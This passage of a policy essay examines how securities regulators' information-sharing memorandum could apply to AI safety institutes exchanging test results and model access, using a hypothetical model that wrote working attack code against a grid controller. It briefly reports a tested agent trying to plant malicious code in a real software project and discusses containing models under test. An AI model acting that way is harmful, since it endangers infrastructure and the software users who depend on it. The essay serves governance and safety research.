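| Screening | Carries over, with information security added | Needs further change: reviewers must also check how the institute contains its tests |

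### B asks for the results

B cannot ask for a finding it doesn't know exists, so A has to raise it first. The MMoU's promise of unsolicited help covers this, but only as far as A thinks reasonable. A could tell B that it has a serious finding about this make of controller without naming the model.

B's written request would then look much like a securities regulator's, describing what B wants, why it would help, and what precautions A should take. A would also learn from the request that B's grid depends on a vulnerable controller, so the duty to keep requests confidential matters here as much as the duty to protect the answer.

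The form needs a different entry for the purpose of a request. On IOSCO's form, a securities regulator states which laws somebody may have broken, but Kestrel has broken none. B could instead name the equipment at risk and say what it will do with the information. The entry has to be specific, because having to name a suspected breach also limits how much a securities regulator can ask for. If B only had to cite "AI risk", it could request every result on every model.

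The request also needs a deadline. The MMoU sets none, and even the Enhanced MMoU allows a regulator seven working days just to acknowledge a request. Kestrel's 30-day test period contains about 21 working days, so the acknowledgement alone could take a third of it.

The memorandum bars a regulator from refusing a request because the conduct is lawful in its own country. Similarly, A should not refuse B's request because A's grid uses a different controller. A's institute would need a legal mandate to work on a risk that affects only foreigners, just as a securities regulator needs one to investigate when it has no interest of its own in the case.

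### What B may do with them

A recipient under the MMoU may use bank records in a public trial. B's institute has no trial to prepare, so A can limit it to checking whether the grid is exposed, warning the electricity companies and the controller's manufacturer, and planning its own tests. These limits make test results easier to protect than evidence. If B's government later wanted to fine Kestrel, its regulator could make a separate request, much as supervisors do when they find signs of fraud.

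Before passing anything to the electricity companies, B's institute could check that they will keep it secret and won't use it to compete, as the MMoU requires before a regulator gives a file to an exchange. The institute should also apply the ban on competitive use to itself, since B may have its own AI developers that would like to know what Kestrel's model can do.

Offensive use is a harder problem, and the MMoU does not address it. A would most obviously send a warning to B's cyber-defence agency, but in some countries, including Britain, that agency is part of an intelligence service that also breaks into foreign networks. An unknown flaw in a substation controller is valuable to such a service until the manufacturer fixes it. A could require B to promise not to use the flaw, but would have little chance of detecting a breach.

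A can reduce this risk by sending less. The electricity companies need to know which controller is affected, and the manufacturer needs the details of the flaw. Hardly anyone in B needs the attack code or the prompts that produced it. Because B must explain why each item would help, A has a reason to leave out the code and prompts.

However, B also needs to know how A ran the test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing the wording of the prompts can significantly alter a model's score. It also reports an argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology exam questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Kestrel's result is stronger evidence than an exam score because the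 attack code worked, but B would still want to know how many attempts A allowed, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. A could send these details without sending the code.

### Demands for disclosure and refusals

If a newspaper or a court demanded the results, B's institute would warn A and claim any exemption available under B's law, as the MMoU requires. A would then need to tell Kestrel, which has signed nothing with B and may have the most to lose. B should also have to report thefts and accidental leaks, which the MMoU does not require. As with bank records, the protection these promises give depends on the exemptions in B's statutes.

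The MMoU's duty of confidentiality has no end date, but an agreement covering findings about a model's capabilities may need one, because those findings become less sensitive as other models catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Within about half a year, an attacker might therefore be able to download a model as capable as Kestrel's, and the bare fact that Kestrel's could break into the controller would no longer be very sensitive. The attack code stays dangerous until the electricity companies have installed a fix, and Kestrel's trade secrets may stay valuable for years. An agreement could set a date for reviewing whether the general finding should stay secret and keep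 the rest confidential indefinitely.

Two of the MMoU's grounds for refusal would apply with little change. A could refuse B's request because A's own law forbids it to answer, or because refusal serves the public interest. The ground about criminal proceedings would rarely matter. A would still have to give reasons and consult B, although the reasons might be sensitive. If A refused because its own military bases had the same flaw, for example, it would have difficulty telling B why.

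The memorandum's treatment of private parties has to change. A securities regulator does not need a bank's agreement to send the bank's records abroad, but A may need Kestrel's agreement to share its own findings, because their contract may otherwise forbid it.

### B asks for the model

Under the MMoU, the requested authority gathers evidence on the other regulator's behalf, and A and B could arrange model access in the same way. B would send A its test tasks, and A would run them on Kestrel's model and return the answers. Kestrel would not have to open its systems to another organisation, though its contract with A would have to allow tests on behalf of others. B would have to show A its tests, which might reveal other weaknesses in B's grid, and would depend on A's skill in running them. B could send a tester to watch, unless A's export controls treated this as giving a foreigner the technology.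 The MMoU leaves the question of costs open, but an AI agreement might do better to charge the requesting institute for the computing.

If B wants to use the model directly, most of the MMoU's rules no longer help. A has no right to give away Kestrel's model. A can recommend B to Kestrel, but Kestrel decides whether to grant access, and its contract with B then determines what B may test and what B may do with the answers.

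Screening could still be useful, because Kestrel also needs to know whether B can keep a secret. A list of screened AI institutes could help developers as FINMA's list of trusted foreign authorities helps Swiss firms. Belfield expects that developers would rather not provide access in many tailored ways or repeat the same information to each institute. Kestrel would probably do its own checks before giving anyone its most capable model, but it could start from a common review.

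Direct access also creates a danger that a bank file does not, because a model under test can act on the outside world. The British institute found this in August, when an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. An access agreement therefore has to cover how the tester isolates the model, who can stop a test, and who pays for any damage. Access is safer than a file in one respect, since Kestrel can close B's account in minutes, whereas A cannot recall a report. If Kestrel runs the model on its own servers, B holds only its transcripts and notes, so a thief could not steal a copy of the model from B and a court could not order B to hand one over.

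### A draft questionnaire for AI institutes

The questions below are an illustration, and no institute uses them. The first nine follow the order of IOSCO's.

| No. | Subject of IOSCO's question | Draft question for an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power to obtain records | What can you obtain from developers by law, what only by agreement, and what happens if they refuse? |
| 2 | Power to take statements | Can you question a developer's staff about how they trained a model and what safeguards it has? |
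| 3 | Power to share with foreign authorities | Which laws let you give a foreign institute scores, methods and transcripts, or run tests for it? |
| 4 | Subjects covered | Can you share findings on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical weapons, and on models that evade human control? |
| 5 | Help without an interest of one's own | Can you help if the risk affects only another country? |
| 6 | Record-keeping | Do you record the model version, settings, prompts and number of attempts, and when must you delete them? |
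| 7 | Secrecy and blocking laws | Which classification rules, export controls or emergency powers could stop you from sharing? |
| 8 | Limits on the recipient's use | Does your law stop a recipient from using your findings to warn companies or plan its own tests? |
| 9 | Confidentiality | Which courts, legislators, journalists and government agencies, including intelligence services, could obtain foreign material from you, and how could you resist? |
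| 10 | None | Who can open foreign material, how do you vet them, where do you store it, and how would you detect and report a breach? |
| 11 | None | Have developers agreed that you may share findings, with whom, and can they withdraw their consent after seeing a result? |

Britain's institute would have a fairly good answer to question 9, because British law has an exemption for information that other governments share in confidence. Its answer to question 1 would be weak, because it obtains models only by agreement. The American institute, CAISI, would have to describe the export controls of June 2026 under question 7, and could not promise that nothing similar would happen again. If membership required a strict pass on all eleven questions, there would probably be few members or none.

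Partial membership would therefore be more practical. Like the Enhanced MMoU, an AI agreement could have two lists, one for institutes that may receive test results and one for those that may also use models. An institute that cannot compel developers could still qualify to receive results, because keeping them confidential does not require that power. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes something similar for the network itself. Core members would need strong cybersecurity and would see everything the members share, while associate members would see only part of it.

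Reviewers could check most of the answers on paper, as IOSCO does, but checking those on security would take specialists and probably visits, as in the OECD's reviews of tax authorities. Reviewers would also need a scale for rating security, such as the five-level one from the research organisation RAND that Belfield describes. An organisation at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and its own dishonest employees, but according to Belfield, no AI company had reached that level in 2024. It would be hard to justify requiring tighter security of institutes than developers could manage themselves if the institutes received only test results, but less hard for anyone who wanted a copy of the model.

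### Sharing with one institute or with ten

Signing the MMoU gives a regulator the right to ask for material such as a bank file, which goes only to the regulator that asked and not to the other 129 or so signatories. This is easy to overlook in discussions of an AI network, where "sharing with members" often means sending the same thing to all of them.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that receive the Kestrel results. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2% if A sends the results only to B and about 18% if A sends them to ten institutes. This is in addition to the risk that A or Kestrel leaks them.

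The 2% is an assumption, and real risks would be neither equal nor independent. If all ten institutes used the same file-transfer software, one flaw could expose every copy at once, and the chance of at least one leak would be below 18%. Unequal risks matter more. If nine of the institutes each had a 1% chance of a leak and the tenth, with poor security, had a 15% chance, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. Without the tenth, it would be under 9%. Good screening could therefore reduce the risk more than a modest cut in the number of recipients.

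Sending material only to countries that ask for it does not limit how widely it spreads if they all ask. All ten countries might use the same controller, and A would have good reason to warn them all. It could then send all ten a short warning and give the full results only to those that show they need them. Adan and colleagues suggest that the network might one day have a clearing house for information. This would save institutes from answering the same question repeatedly, but a central store of findings on unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.

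### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed proposal on what the two leading institutes should give the rest of the network. It sorts each type of information into one of three tiers, based on whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
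|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards and software for testing, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of capabilities, test results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Pre-release access, test results shared before release, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the network by default; possibly share with particular allies |

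Both of B's requests fall into the "high trust" tier. Thurnherr puts such requests there because a leak could help a developer's competitors or a rival state, and because developers might stop cooperating with an institute that shared too freely. If B had waited until Kestrel released the model, its request for results would have moved into the "gray area", and its request for access would no longer have concerned pre-release access.

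Thurnherr's argument is mostly about sharing by default, so it is not a case against an arrangement like the MMoU, in which B makes a request, A decides, and only B receives the answer. Thurnherr also leaves room for sharing with trusted allies, as Britain did in 2024 when it gave the United States its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The disagreement is over who decides which allies to trust. Under Thurnherr's proposal each institute could decide for itself, whereas screening would give them all the same answer.

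There is a good case for letting A decide alone, because its government may know from its intelligence services that B's institute has been hacked, and would not want to tell a panel of foreign reviewers. For tests that involve national security, Adan and colleagues think the best partners may be institutes whose countries already share intelligence and have suitable secure systems. But only a few countries have these relationships, and an institute outside them has no way to qualify. With screening, it would learn which law or security measure to improve. A common review would also save effort, since each pair of the network's ten members would otherwise have to assess each other.

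Thurnherr's default seems right for unreleased models, because a general duty to share would bring the highest risk of leaks and the least support from developers. Screened requests would work best as an exception, for findings another country needs to protect something specific. They could be used more freely in the "gray area", where the model is already public and an institute mainly has to protect its test methods and the developer's secrets.

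### Developers and their governments can say no

Unlike securities regulators, AI institutes mostly cannot compel anyone to give them information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that changing this in Britain would take legislation. Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to volunteer their models if they know the results will be shared more widely. A sharing agreement could then leave everyone with less information than before.

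Developers benefit from the tests, so they are less likely to withdraw altogether. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress in October 2024 to give the American institute a statutory basis. Anthropic also accepted the transfer of Britain's Sonnet results to the United States. However, that transfer went to one close ally, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would react to ten recipients.

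The timing of consent matters because if A asks Kestrel for permission after finding the flaw, Kestrel can block exactly the results that would embarrass it. If the contract already allows A to pass serious findings about critical infrastructure to screened institutes, Kestrel has to decide before it knows what A will find. Kestrel might refuse to sign, but A would then at least know Kestrel's position on sharing before testing began.

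Scholefield and colleagues propose a binding treaty that would remove the need for consent. Developers training models above a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits, overseen by a network of institutes with the authority to pause development. This would deal with the problem far more thoroughly than anything modelled on the MMoU, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify the treaty and give foreign officials power over their companies. IOSCO avoided this kind of difficulty by not attempting a treaty.

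Even a willing developer may need its government's approval. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation a senior official gave Politico: "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. It reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction had lasted 17 days. If A's government had imposed a pause of that length on the day of B's first request, the pause would have ended on day 29, one day before Kestrel's test period ran out.

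Screening like IOSCO's would not have predicted this, because the White House made a request rather than relying on a law that reviewers could have read. The MMoU would not have prevented it either, since a signatory may refuse on grounds of essential national interest, but it would have required A to explain its refusal and consult B. An AI agreement could go a little further by limiting how many days a government may take to protect its own systems first.

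### Results that change before release

An enforcement request concerns past events. The options trade in the Larch case happened on 9 March, and the bank's record of it will be the same in a year. But Kestrel may change its model several times before release, so by the time B reads A's report, the model may refuse to attack the controller or may have become better at attacking it.

Changes to the model after testing can mostly be handled with paperwork. A can identify the version it tested and promise to tell B if a later one gives a different result. A harder problem is that B may read too much into a report that contains no bad news. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own statement that tests cannot currently certify a system as "safe". A bank can confirm that an account received no payments in March, whereas A can report only that its testers did not get the model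 to do something in the time they had.

Speed matters more here than in most securities cases. A regulator that waits four months for bank records may still win its case, but B gains most from a warning that arrives before the public, including criminals, can use the model. An agreement could have a fast procedure for such warnings, which A would send within a day or two, and a slower one for full results. The MMoU's provision for urgent requests by telephone is a modest precedent for this.

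### Leaks to attackers and rival states

Unlike a leaked bank file, which harms the people named in it, a leaked test result could harm people who have nothing to do with Kestrel, because attackers could learn from it that a certain kind of attack is possible and roughly how to attempt it. Thurnherr adds that a result can lead competitors to lines of research they would not otherwise have considered promising.

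Keeping results secret is also risky, because another model may find the flaw in the controller, and B's electricity companies cannot fix what they do not know about. The case for telling B is strong when a flaw has a known remedy. It is much weaker when nobody can yet defend against what the test found, such as a model's ability to help design a dangerous virus, and A might reasonably refuse to share findings of that kind while still sending B those it can act on.

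Rival states are a separate problem, because IOSCO's screening is politically neutral. Regulators from China, Russia and Syria all qualified for the MMoU on the strength of their laws. The United States is very unlikely to send China details of how an American model attacks power grids, however good China's secrecy laws are. An institute could refuse each request on national-interest grounds, but a member whose requests were always refused would gain little from joining. An AI agreement would probably need to limit membership openly, or let each institute name the members it will exchange results with.

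Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for safer subjects for joint work. They worry that cooperation could make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival more than oneself, reveal national secrets, or give the other side a chance to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that the most suitable areas may be shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI. They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A method for isolating a model during tests might also be shared without revealing anything important,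 but the Kestrel results could not be.

### Countries with no models to offer

Almost any country can be useful to a securities regulator, because a fraudster can open an account almost anywhere. But advanced AI models come from very few countries, so a country that shares its test results with others may never need to ask them for anything similar.

They could offer other things. Belfield suggests that institutes could specialise, with one studying how models reason internally and another studying whether models help people acquire dangerous biological skills. B could test Kestrel's model in its own languages or on equipment that A does not have, and could tell A when criminals in B start using AI in new ways. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that an incident in one region could have cascading effects worldwide, so A may also benefit directly if B fixes its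 controllers.

The exchange of securities information was also unbalanced, but a few countries with large markets made many of the requests. They had a reason to press smaller countries to change their laws, and could offer access to their investors in return. In AI, the countries that want the information have the least to bargain with. The EU is a partial exception, because developers want to sell to its large market and its AI Act gives it powers over models sold there. A smaller country would have to persuade A that its help in testing is worth the risk of a leak.
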